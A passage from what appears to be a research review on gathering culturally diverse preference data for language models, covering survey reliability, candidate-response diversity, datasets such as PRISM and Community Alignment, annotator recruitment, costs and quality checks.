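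The figure is probably somewhat too low. A language model had to translate phrases such as "showing modesty and restraint in public" into Schwartz's ten values, and any mistranslation pulls the accuracy towards 0.50. Participants also chose fewer than three values per question on average, which leaves few pairs to test. It would help to compare the figure with how well people's rankings match their own when they answer the same question again a month later. If that match were only 0.60, the questionnaire would look much less weak.

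The weight participants gave to each value also depended on the topic of the question. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity carried more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but self-direction carried more in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). Some of this difference must come from the lists of values offered with each question, although participants could add their own. Still, a reward model that had learned only that a community prizes conformity would lead to poor advice for a user choosing a career.

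Communities also differed in the situations they picked as revealing, though their choices of broad topics differed only slightly. Chinese participants chose family and kinship 1.3 percentage points more often than the average of the four cultures, and Singaporeans chose religion 2.1 points more often. The differences were clearer within topics. For example, all four communities chose arts and traditions about equally often but picked different subtopics. Two datasets with the same number of questions on a topic may therefore cover different parts of life.

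### Survey answers from language models

Researchers also give value surveys to models to find out which culture a model resembles or whether training has moved it towards the target culture. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the reliability of such measurements in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries' human answers. A change of format could therefore move a model's answers further than a country's answers typically are from the average.

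Earlier research forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy using a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. A preference pair also forces a choice, so unless annotators can record a tie, it will show a winner even when the annotator had no preference.

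They also found that a few cultural dimensions do not reliably predict the rest. When they grouped countries by one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the groups matched those from all six little better than chance, in both the human data and the models' answers. Even when models were told to answer as people of a given country, their answers were further from the human answers than those of people from different countries were from one another.

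Those models are old by now, but the problem persists in newer work. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models ten questions each from the surveys behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two axes of values. For each model and question they computed

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

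The ratio divides noise (the spread of answers over repeated runs plus the spread over 30 wordings of the prompt) by signal (the spread between the models' average answers). Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 usable cases. Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Most of the twelve models were small, but larger ones from 2026 also vary a good deal. When Wightman and colleagues repeated each question 20 times, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of the questions, and DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.

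These surveys still measure something. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, every model that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half, as in earlier work, which supports the broad finding of a Western lean. Their ratio is also a strict test, because when models resemble one another, the denominator is small and they fail even if all of them differ plainly from Egypt. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports that six models changed their choices substantially when the options were reordered, but no order made them resemble people. Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

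Only coarse conclusions can be reliable with this much noise. If a policy moves half a unit towards Japan after training, the developers learn little from that until they repeat the test with other wordings and option orders. Even a stable result only shows how the model answers the survey. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that a model may endorse a value when asked about it and contradict that value in other text it writes.

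### What a preference label records

Preference pairs are less abstract than questionnaires because annotators judge actual answers to actual prompts. But a choice between two answers reflects everything the annotator noticed about them. Yao and colleagues examined how often values were among the reasons in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated models' answers and explained their ratings. They used only the conversations marked as guided by values or controversy, where values ought to matter most, and had a language model sort the written explanations by the reasons given. Helpfulness came up in 55.7% of the explanations, factual accuracy in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4%, and agreement with the annotator's values in 11.4%.

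Yao and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how different the values expressed in the two answers were. From the most similar pairs to the most different, 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% of explanations mentioned values. If values drove the choices, this share should increase with the difference, but it rose only from the first group to the second and then fell.

These numbers probably understate the role of values. People do not write down every reason, and someone who calls an answer "more helpful" may mean that its advice would work in her family. Language models also sorted the reasons and estimated which values each answer expressed, and errors in those estimates would obscure any trend across the four groups. The study gives good reason to distrust the label, but it does not reliably estimate how much values matter.

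A preference label alone does not show whether an annotator chose an answer for its usefulness or for its fit with her values. Suppose her score for an answer is the sum of the two. Response B, the indirect refusal, beats A by 1.5 on usefulness because it is better written, while A beats B by 0.5 on values because she believes in plain speech. B's total is higher by 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model she chooses B about 73% of the time, and the reward model learns to treat indirect refusals as her community's preference. If the two answers had been equally useful, she would have chosen A about 62% of the time.

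If usefulness and values varied independently across candidate responses, the differences in usefulness would average out over enough pairs, and a preference for frankness would become detectable. The problem arises when the two are correlated. A model trained on far more English advice columns than any other kind may write its frankest advice most fluently, and annotators who reward the fluency will appear to prefer frankness. More annotators would not help, since they would all see responses with the same correlation.

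Considering only the position an answer takes is no safer. In one pair from Re3Culture, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean stressed that information should be accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant stressed that misinformation harms society and public order. They could easily disagree about a true report that might cause panic.

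Yao and colleagues therefore recommend asking people directly for their values. Participants wrote each answer to follow a ranking of values they had just made, so it is not surprising that an AI judge found 95.3% of the answers consistent with those values. When Yao and colleagues swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, the judge still accepted 84.5%, which suggests that the order of the values adds only a little. Rankings from the same culture and topic resembled one another more than rankings from other cultures or topics did, so they may carry over to related questions.

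It is unknown whether the rankings make a better training signal. Yao and colleagues did not train a reward model or a policy on them, and a ranked list of values does not by itself determine which of two candidate responses should win. A simpler experiment would be to keep the preference pair and ask annotators which answer is more useful and, separately, which better fits the values of the people they are speaking for.

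## Writing prompts and generating responses that differ culturally

Asking annotators which of two answers better fits a community's values only works if the answers express different values, so the prompt has to allow for such answers. A question about how many hearts an octopus has doesn't, but many ordinary requests do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, both kinds of annotator will choose based on tone or length, and the dataset will still record their choices as preferences.

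Hiring more annotators does not help, as a small extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes clear. Suppose again that an annotator's score for an answer is the sum of its usefulness and its fit with her values. The probability that she prefers B to A is then

$$p = \sigma(\Delta u + w\,\Delta v)$$

where Δu is the difference in usefulness, Δv is how far apart the answers are on some value, such as frankness, and *w* is the weight she gives that value. Developers want to learn *w*. If Δu is known, the statistical information that *n* such comparisons provide about *w* is

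$$I(w) = n\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta v)^2$$

When two answers express the same values, Δv is zero, and comparing them gives no information about *w*, however many annotators take part. Developers need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate *w* equally well when the answers differ by a tenth of the maximum than when they differ as much as possible.

Disagreement over near-identical answers can also look like a cultural divide. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts and found frequent disagreement, with near-even splits on some pairs. An even split may come from people with opposed tastes, or from people who saw no real difference and picked one anyway.

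### How much training data raises a cultural question

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten public datasets. An item counted as cultural if it involved cultural knowledge, social dynamics, preferences or biases, or merely mentioned things like food and holidays.

| Dataset | Contents | Tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
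| Aya | Instructions crowdsourced from speakers of many languages | 68.0% |
| CulturaX | Web pages for pretraining | 65.0% |
| PRISM | Conversations with rated answers, many about values | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Users' own conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |
| UltraFeedback | Prompts with AI preference labels | 17.9% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT examples | 12.1% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning examples, mostly mathematics | 0.8% |

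These percentages overstate how many prompts are cultural. The tagger counted about 95% of translation requests as cultural, including a request to translate a fantasy scene about a knight into Brazilian Portuguese. Manual filtering for CARE kept only a minority of Aya's items. People also found the tagging hard, with Krippendorff's alpha among three annotators ranging from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language.

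The drop in the share of cultural content from pretraining to later stages is probably smaller than it looks, because the tagger processed whole web pages but only the user's side of the fine-tuning data, and longer texts are more likely to mention something cultural. The comparison among the fine-tuning sets is fairer. In every dataset, most cultural items concerned knowledge or passing mentions, so prompts on which two communities might want different advice are a small part of an already small share.

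Chat logs such as ShareLM contain real prompts, but only from people who already use chatbots. Prompts written by community members are richer, especially when the instructions steer them towards what they care about, as PRISM's did. However, each person asks something different. In PRISM, only one annotator judged each prompt, so nobody can tell whether two people would have disagreed about the same answers. Finding that out requires several people to judge the same prompts, which developers often write in English and translate.

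### What translation changes

Translated prompts keep their original topics, such as Thanksgiving. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left a prompt about SAT scores out of their translations because it would not make sense abroad. But leaving out unsuitable prompts doesn't add the topics that Italians ask about and Americans do not. Sahu and colleagues likewise conclude that translating a dataset without adapting it to local life does not make it more culturally diverse.

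One of their experiments suggests that such data may offer little. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages, kept the 15% of items tagged as cultural, and fine-tuned a small multilingual model on them. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, and by 5 in mathematics. The experiment used SFT on a model that developers had already tuned, so preference data might do better, but filtering a generic collection looks like a poor substitute for writing cultural prompts.

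Translation also changes how models respond, though the direction varies. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on practical tasks set in particular cultures. Accuracy was about 44.5% with the original prompts in 14 languages and 36.4% with English translations. The paper suggests that translation may dilute the cultural context. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found the opposite for values. Nearly all of the 26 models it tested, including models built for Arabic, matched local values slightly less well in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. The results don't show whether the models understood the cultures less well in those languages or simply handled the languages less well. Writing prompts in the community's language is therefore sensible, but developers can't count on it to bring out the community's values in the candidate responses.

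Translation can make wording worse, though the measured losses are modest. *Pak3H* (2026) compared raw machine translations of prompts into Urdu with versions that people had adapted for Pakistan. The adapted prompts raised a model's win rate on general instructions from 26.2% to 29.3%, which seems like weak evidence of the "severe semantic drift and cultural loss" the paper describes. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), people rated the appropriateness of emails translated between English and Japanese. The average rating was 5.52 when the model was told only to translate, and 5.72 when it was also told who the audience was. *The Art of Asking* (2025) describes two remedies for stilted translated prompts: filtering or polishing the data afterwards, and rewriting the prompts before a model answers them.

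Translations can also supply the preference pairs. *CAPO* (2025) used machine translations that a person had corrected, with the corrected version as the chosen answer and the raw one as the rejected answer. These labels are real human judgments and require no extra annotation. However, both versions translate the same source sentence, so a policy trained on them can learn fluency and accuracy but very little about what a community would consider appropriate to say.

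### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked whether models' usual answers cover the range people want. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and had Llama-3.3-70B answer each briefly. They added three more answers selected by hand from the same model, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two used in the Inglehart–Welzel map. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

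The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample was representative of its country by age, gender, education and region. Participants chose their favourite of the four answers to each of 20 prompts. A choice counted as 1 if the answer was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices on it. In all five countries the scores spread widely around the middle.

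The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models from early 2025 or before, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer fell to one side or the other of the balanced one. GPT-4o agreed with the hand labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. To measure overlap with people, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of human scores were at or above both. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional and survival values.

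The 41% describes what people wanted only when they passed over the model's default answer, so it does not mean that 59% of people dislike what models write. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice among four answers. The scores exclude these choices. The default usually resembled one of the hand-picked answers, so including them would have skewed the scores.

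Leaving out so many choices also makes the individual scores noisy. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts would concern the two dimensions. If these were split evenly and an American chose the default on 61% of them, fewer than three choices per dimension would remain. People picking at random among the other three answers would then get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a good part of the spread could appear even if everyone had the same tastes.

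The comparison between countries matters most for a cultural reward signal, and the study found similar distributions in all five, although the same two dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. Survey questions about abortion or the importance of God divide countries in a way that a request for travel tips may not. The study is therefore better evidence that models neglect some people in every country than that they neglect particular national cultures.

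### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually produce candidate responses by sampling from a model several times. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, makes the wording more varied. Even at a temperature of 1, only 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged over the models. Changing the temperature did not reliably raise these rates. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

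Preference training is one cause of this uniformity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) cites several studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced the variety of a model's answers. In its hypothetical example, 55% of a population favours one remedy for income inequality, but a model picks that remedy 99% of the time, so it rarely gives the answers that the other 45% prefer. When developers sample candidate responses for a new dataset from such a model, the new annotators mostly see answers that earlier annotators favoured.

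Sampling more answers per prompt is an inefficient way to get a traditional one. If every answer independently had the same chance of being traditional, and 15% of four-answer sets included at least one, that chance would be about 4%. A developer would then need about 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and annotators can hardly compare that many carefully.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers at once, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively-correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction named no particular value, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's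 new answers suggested starting the task for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down as worthwhile in itself. The models could evidently write such answers but seldom did by default.

### What a policy can learn from each kind of candidate set

To test the effect on training, the researchers used the opening prompts of PRISM's conversations, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing. They prepared three sets of candidate answers: four ordinary samples from Llama-3.3-70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four diversified answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o then chose the answer in each set that best expressed a given value. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, its accuracy was 85.8% for the traditional/secular-rational dimension and 78.3% for the other dimension.

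They adapted Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in four ways. Prompt steering placed ten chosen answers in the prompt as examples. SFT trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, and DPO and GRPO each started from the model after SFT. For GRPO, the judge set the reward by comparing each new answer with a stored candidate. The same judge then compared the adapted model's answers with the original model's, so a 50% win rate means no change. The table gives win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, first with the answers from 21 models and then with the diversified answers.

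| Target value | Prompt steering | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 50% → 54% | 50% → 57% | 53% → 70% | 50% → 64% |
| Traditional | 51% → 53% | 56% → 70% | 56% → 81% | 58% → 83% |
| Self-expression | 55% → 77% | 52% → 77% | 63% → 96% | 54% → 88% |
| Survival | 49% → 43% | 61% → 74% | 62% → 81% | 65% → 80% |

No method gained much from the ordinary candidates, even when 21 models supplied them. With diversified candidates from a single model, the fine-tuning methods mostly reached 70% to 90%, but only 55% to 70% for secular-rational values across both model sizes, perhaps because the original models already leaned towards those values. Prompt steering towards survival values did worse with the diversified sets than with the 21 models' answers, although the paper says the diversified sets improved results across methods and values.

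This experiment also suggests that better annotation can't make up for candidate answers that are too similar. Training achieved little on such answers, even though one judge both labelled all the pairs and later graded the results, which made the labels more consistent with the test than any panel of people could make them.

The GRPO results are harder to interpret than those for DPO. GRPO tended to collapse on ordinary candidates, with some models refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers raised the KL penalty β, often to 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model on diversified candidates. A stronger penalty by itself pushes the win rate towards 50%. DPO used a β of 0.05 in nearly every run and showed the same gap, so the main finding doesn't depend on GRPO.

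### The model's own idea of diversity

Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the failure on ordinary candidates is stronger evidence than the success on diversified ones. If a policy can't learn two of the broadest known differences in values from a dataset, it is unlikely to learn subtler ones from it. But success on those two dimensions is little evidence that a policy can learn subtler differences, such as how to refuse a cousin. The judge's approval is also weaker evidence here, because nobody asked religious or security-minded people whether they preferred the newly trained models.

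The judge may have rewarded explicit statements of values. Some of Llama's diversified answers opened with phrases such as "As someone who values productivity". One model, steered towards secular-rational values with such examples, began its answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective" and called itself a critical thinker. Such openings could easily become a spurious feature. When the researchers built their own dataset, they told the model to leave them out.

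A deeper limit is that the range of responses depends on how the model interprets "diverse values". For the loan prompt, it might generate a frank refusal, a compassionate loan, a repayment contract and an appeal to family duty. If people in the target community would send word through an aunt, and the model doesn't generate that response, annotators can only choose the least foreign of the four. The dataset won't show that an option was missing.

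Letting people add answers would expose some of these gaps. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, Zhang, Milli and colleagues invited participants to describe a better answer when none suited them, but the main survey did not offer this. In the story games in *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026), players could pick one of several generated options or submit their own, and the system checked new options for similarity and quality before showing them. Players chose what would make an engaging story, so the data are not evidence about culture. The same design would still suit a cultural dataset, because the similarity check catches repetition and people's own suggestions reveal answers the model did not generate.

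### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used diversified candidates to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% of the 27,172 in PRISM. Each conversation has two to four turns. Annotators choose among three diversified answers and a default one in the first turn, and among four diversified answers in later turns. All the answers come from Llama-3.3-70B, so the whole dataset reflects the kinds of diversity that one model produces.

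The prompts come from two of the sources described earlier. Llama wrote 1,146 English prompts, which professionals translated, and annotators wrote the rest. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. But the shared prompts avoid much of what people disagree about, because Llama was instructed not to write about politics, health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could write about such topics themselves, and their guidelines suggested religion, family and politics. They were also told to give only their personal opinion, so the labels do not record what they believe their community expects. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons.

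In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) argue that PRISM and Community Alignment mainly capture preferences among generic assistant answers and do not isolate the values behind them. They instead start from a person's survey replies and have a model write a dilemma with one answer that fits the replies and one that opposes them. The two answers differ on the intended value by design, but no person has compared them.

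*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), an early test of Community Alignment's labels, fitted a reward model with a part shared by all annotators and a personal part for each. It used English comparisons from 200 people, with a median of 225 pairs each. The shared part raised accuracy on unseen pairs from about 64% to 67%, but the personal parts added nothing measurable. The method did recover personal differences that the researchers had planted in synthetic data, so it can find them when they are strong. However, it looked only for differences that appear as simple directions in an existing reward model's internal representation, which may barely encode the values on which people differ. The test also used only English data and had no separate term for each country, so it doesn't show whether annotators in Brazil and India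 want different answers.

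## Finding annotators and paying for their judgments

Whether a dataset reflects what people in Brazil or India want depends on which of them took part. To learn how a farming family refuses a cousin's request for a loan, developers need someone from such a family who has heard of the project, can use its software, understands the instructions and finds the pay worth the time. Each of these conditions excludes some people, and the exclusions are rarely random.

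### Where annotators come from

Crowdwork platforms, where people sign up for short paid tasks, supply annotators quickly, but their coverage is very uneven. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and counted Prolific's workers who were fluent in English.

| Residence | Fluent English speakers | Of these, born where they live |
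|---|---|---|
| United States | 38,114 | 36,205 |
| United Kingdom | 37,408 | 33,678 |
| South Africa | 7,061 | 6,584 |
| Mexico | 2,021 | 1,943 |
| Chile | 455 | 416 |
| Asia, without Israel | 196 | 32 |
| All countries | 111,572 | 100,585 |

Two countries supplied about two thirds of the pool, and every eligible worker in Africa lived in South Africa. Coverage has changed since then. In 2026 Agarwal and colleagues recruited evaluators from India, Brazil and Japan on Prolific, but found too few in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tried to balance its participants by education but gave up, partly because Prolific had so few Chinese participants. It adds that many Prolific workers are experienced at evaluating AI, so ordinary users may behave differently.

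Other platforms have different gaps. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) used Figure Eight, which drew workers from several crowdwork channels. A third of the study's 555 contributors came from Venezuela.

Data-labelling firms recruit to a client's requirements and can reach countries where platforms have few workers. A professional language-service firm annotated the preferences in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), which cover all 22 countries of the Arab League. However, these firms tend to supply graduates. The vendor for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of models that operate computers, recruited 56% of its annotators in India, 24% in Nigeria and 4% in Ethiopia. It looked for people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 40% of the pool it called non-technical had degrees in engineering. The task explains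 some of this, but Sahu and colleagues asked in-house annotators to identify cultural content, and all of them also had at least a bachelor's degree.

Researchers can work closely with annotators they recruit at universities. For *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), nine undergraduates wrote questions about Portuguese culture. The researchers held a trial round, discussed the results with the students and met them regularly afterwards, which is hard to do with hundreds of strangers online. But all nine were between 19 and 25, and few people that age have faced decisions such as whether to lend a relative money.

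Public websites cost little per judgment, but they don't show researchers much about who is judging. The French government runs one, described in *compar:IA* (2026), where visitors write prompts and vote on the answers. Its developers are considering optional questions about broad user categories. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a French-language vote came from Lille or Dakar.

Survey panels, such as those YouGov used for Zhang, Milli and colleagues, come closest to a cross-section of a country. Online panels still miss people without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues describe how the World Values Survey and its European counterpart send trained interviewers to question people face to face, usually at least 1,200 per country. Interviewers could also read two answers aloud and record which one a person prefers. This would reach people who are offline or cannot read, though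 each judgment would presumably cost far more.

Community organisations could introduce developers to people who would never register on a platform. But a farmers' cooperative or a temple would mostly introduce people who share its outlook, so developers would need to work with several organisations in each community.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of data annotation, objects to calling non-Western populations "hard to reach". It argues that the barriers lie in platform constraints and Western research norms, and that annotation software built for desktop computers favours wealthier workers. This explains part of the problem. Kirk and colleagues told participants that their task would not work on a phone, which excluded anyone with no other way to get online. Better software could include those people, but not people without an internet connection.

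### PRISM, the first large attempt

Early feedback datasets drew on small groups. Kirk and colleagues note that 28 people, all in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback in one of Anthropic's datasets. For their own dataset, PRISM, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

Participants first completed a survey about their age, gender, education, work, marital status, ethnicity, religion, command of English, and countries of birth and residence. They described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality. Average ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average rating for whether a model should reflect their values was 54, with answers spread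 widely above and below it.

Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 talked with language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each of them for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected the participant's values, and two on something people in their community or country disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

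The sample was much broader than earlier ones but still far from global. Nearly half the participants came from the American and British samples, the only ones that Prolific could match to a census. About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a university degree and 2% were Muslim. Of those born in the Middle East, 94% were Israeli. Nineteen people were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but none of them lived in those countries. Because Kirk and colleagues required fluent English and gave instructions in English, 99% of the text is in that language.

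They first tested whether different people raise different topics. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. Of the estimated links between identity and topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Identity therefore had some influence, but people of very different backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. A few asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

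The second analysis ranked the models, and the rankings changed with the participants' region. One model fell seven places among people born in Asia, and another rose seven among people born in Africa. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because only 60 participants were born in Asia, and 91 of the 118 born in Africa were South African. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset, chance alone was enough to change the order of the top ten models.

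In the third analysis, the most relevant to recruitment, Kirk and colleagues let panels drawn from the American and British samples each choose one model for everyone, then checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that others rated poorly. Panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that suited people outside that group less well. In the American data, panels of 100 white people picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than a representative panel's choices did, but left non-white participants worse off, which an average over the whole population would not have shown. No model satisfied most people. The most popular one among Americans had at most a 45% chance of coming first in an opening round.

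### What later datasets changed

| Dataset | People | Countries and languages | Judgments per prompt | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 38 countries; 99% English | 1 | Prolific |
| CARE (2025) | 9 | Chinese, Arab and Japanese speakers, in their own languages | Extra ratings for 75 questions per language | Small team of native speakers |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 | 5 countries; English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Data-labelling firm |
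| Re3Culture (2026) | 924 | China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore | People wrote answers instead of comparing them | Screening for lasting ties to the culture |
| PLURAL (2026) | 2,000 survey respondents | 20 countries; English | None; models wrote the pairs | Existing values surveys |

Community Alignment covers five countries, fewer than PRISM, but its median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also assembled subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries. PRISM includes only nine people born in South Korea and 14 born in France, too few to represent either country. PLURAL covers 20 countries, but it does so by using survey records instead of annotators.

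### A worked budget

Suppose developers want to cover ten communities, with 3,000 comparisons in each, three annotators per comparison and five minutes per judgment. The total is

$$10 \times 3{,}000 \times 3 \times \tfrac{5}{60} = 7{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

Community Alignment's vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90, depending on the annotator's country and education. At those rates, the work would cost between $210,000 and $675,000. The numbers of communities, comparisons and annotators are assumptions, as are the five minutes. Five minutes is plausible because PRISM's participants took 70 minutes on average, including the survey, which is a little under four minutes for each of 19 rated turns.

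| Design | Hours | Cost at $28 | Cost at $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators per comparison | 7,500 | $210,000 | $675,000 |
| Four subgroups, three annotators from each | 30,000 | $840,000 | $2,700,000 |
| Four subgroups on 500 comparisons, three annotators on the rest | 11,250 | $315,000 | $1,012,500 |
| Three annotators, two minutes per judgment | 3,000 | $84,000 | $270,000 |

All the terms multiply, so doubling any one doubles the total cost, but developers have more room to change some than others. Hourly pay varies most. Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators $8 an hour, and at that rate the basic design would cost $60,000. Rushing annotators also saves money, but they may then judge long answers by their opening lines.

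The number of subgroups is the most important choice for a cultural signal. Asking young and old, urban and rural people separately about every comparison quadruples the cost. Asking all four subgroups about only 500 of the 3,000 comparisons raises the cost by half and would still show which kinds of question they disagree on. Zhang, Milli and colleagues similarly collected ten or more judgments on a shared subset of their prompts.

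The budget leaves out translation, management, recruitment and training, and training alone can be a substantial cost. Every Community Alignment annotator had to complete ten practice conversations, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, which may or may not include the practice ones. If annotators are paid for ten practice conversations for every 26 that count, annotation costs rise by 38%.

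The total hourly bill is the same however many people share the work. The basic design needs 9,000 judgments per community, which would take about 134 people at Community Alignment's median of 67 judgments each. The full four-subgroup design would take about 540 people. But two people could also supply all 9,000 judgments, as two did with roughly 15,000 ratings for CARE. Developers who report only the number of comparisons therefore conceal whether the judgments came from more than a hundred members of a community or from two students.

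### Checking work in a language the developers cannot read

A developer who can't read Hindi can't easily tell a careless Hindi annotator from a careful one. Zhang, Milli and colleagues partly addressed this with attention tests, which made up 9.4% of the practice tasks. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, and the answers were an essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The vendor removed anyone who failed twice, and each group of 500 annotators had to pass 85% of the tests before starting the main work.

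Attention tests catch people who aren't reading, but they can't show whether a choice between two sensible answers was sincere. So the researchers also required written explanations, and auditors graded a sample of more than 1,000 practice conversations. During the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. Over the whole project, the vendor and researchers removed more than 350 people.

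Annotators wrote these explanations in English, whatever the language of the conversation, because the vendor's managers had to read them. The task instructions were also in English, and the vendor screened annotators for some command of it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences may therefore not represent places where people don't speak English. For example, the dataset has comparisons in Hindi, but none from Indians who know only Hindi. Developers could instead let annotators write in their own language, machine-translate the explanations for auditors, and pay an independent speaker of that language to check a sample.

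Another option is to test annotators with questions that have known answers. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* required the annotators who validated its test questions to get at least 80% of the control items right. This works for factual questions, but on questions of value it would remove people for belonging to a minority. It may also teach the others to hide their views. *The Consensus Trap* reports that annotators in poorer countries who fear losing their pay suppress their own cultural judgments and guess what the client wants. An annotator who thinks an American company prefers frankness may choose the frank refusal, and her choice will look like her community's preference.

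### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its reply. This is especially harmful in cultural data because the label then reflects an existing model's values, which the project is meant to correct.

Kirk and colleagues asked participants not to use language models to write their texts and warned that they would not pay those who did, but they used no technical barrier. Afterwards they read 100 randomly chosen texts and judged that people had written all of them. If they were right, the true share of machine-written texts was probably below 3%. An automatic detector was less useful. It gave an 88% chance of being machine-written to one comment that the researchers thought was clearly human. Asked in the survey what they used language models for, some participants mentioned "Doing Prolific tests", though they may have meant studies about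 AI.

That check dates from 2023 and covered only written text. A person who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks that answer leaves no text to inspect. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed annotators they suspected of using AI tools to write explanations, but annotators explained fewer than half of their choices. Developers could compare each person's choices with those of popular chatbots and interview anyone who matches one almost perfectly. A close match alone would not justify dismissal, because some people do agree with chatbots.

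### Pay and working conditions

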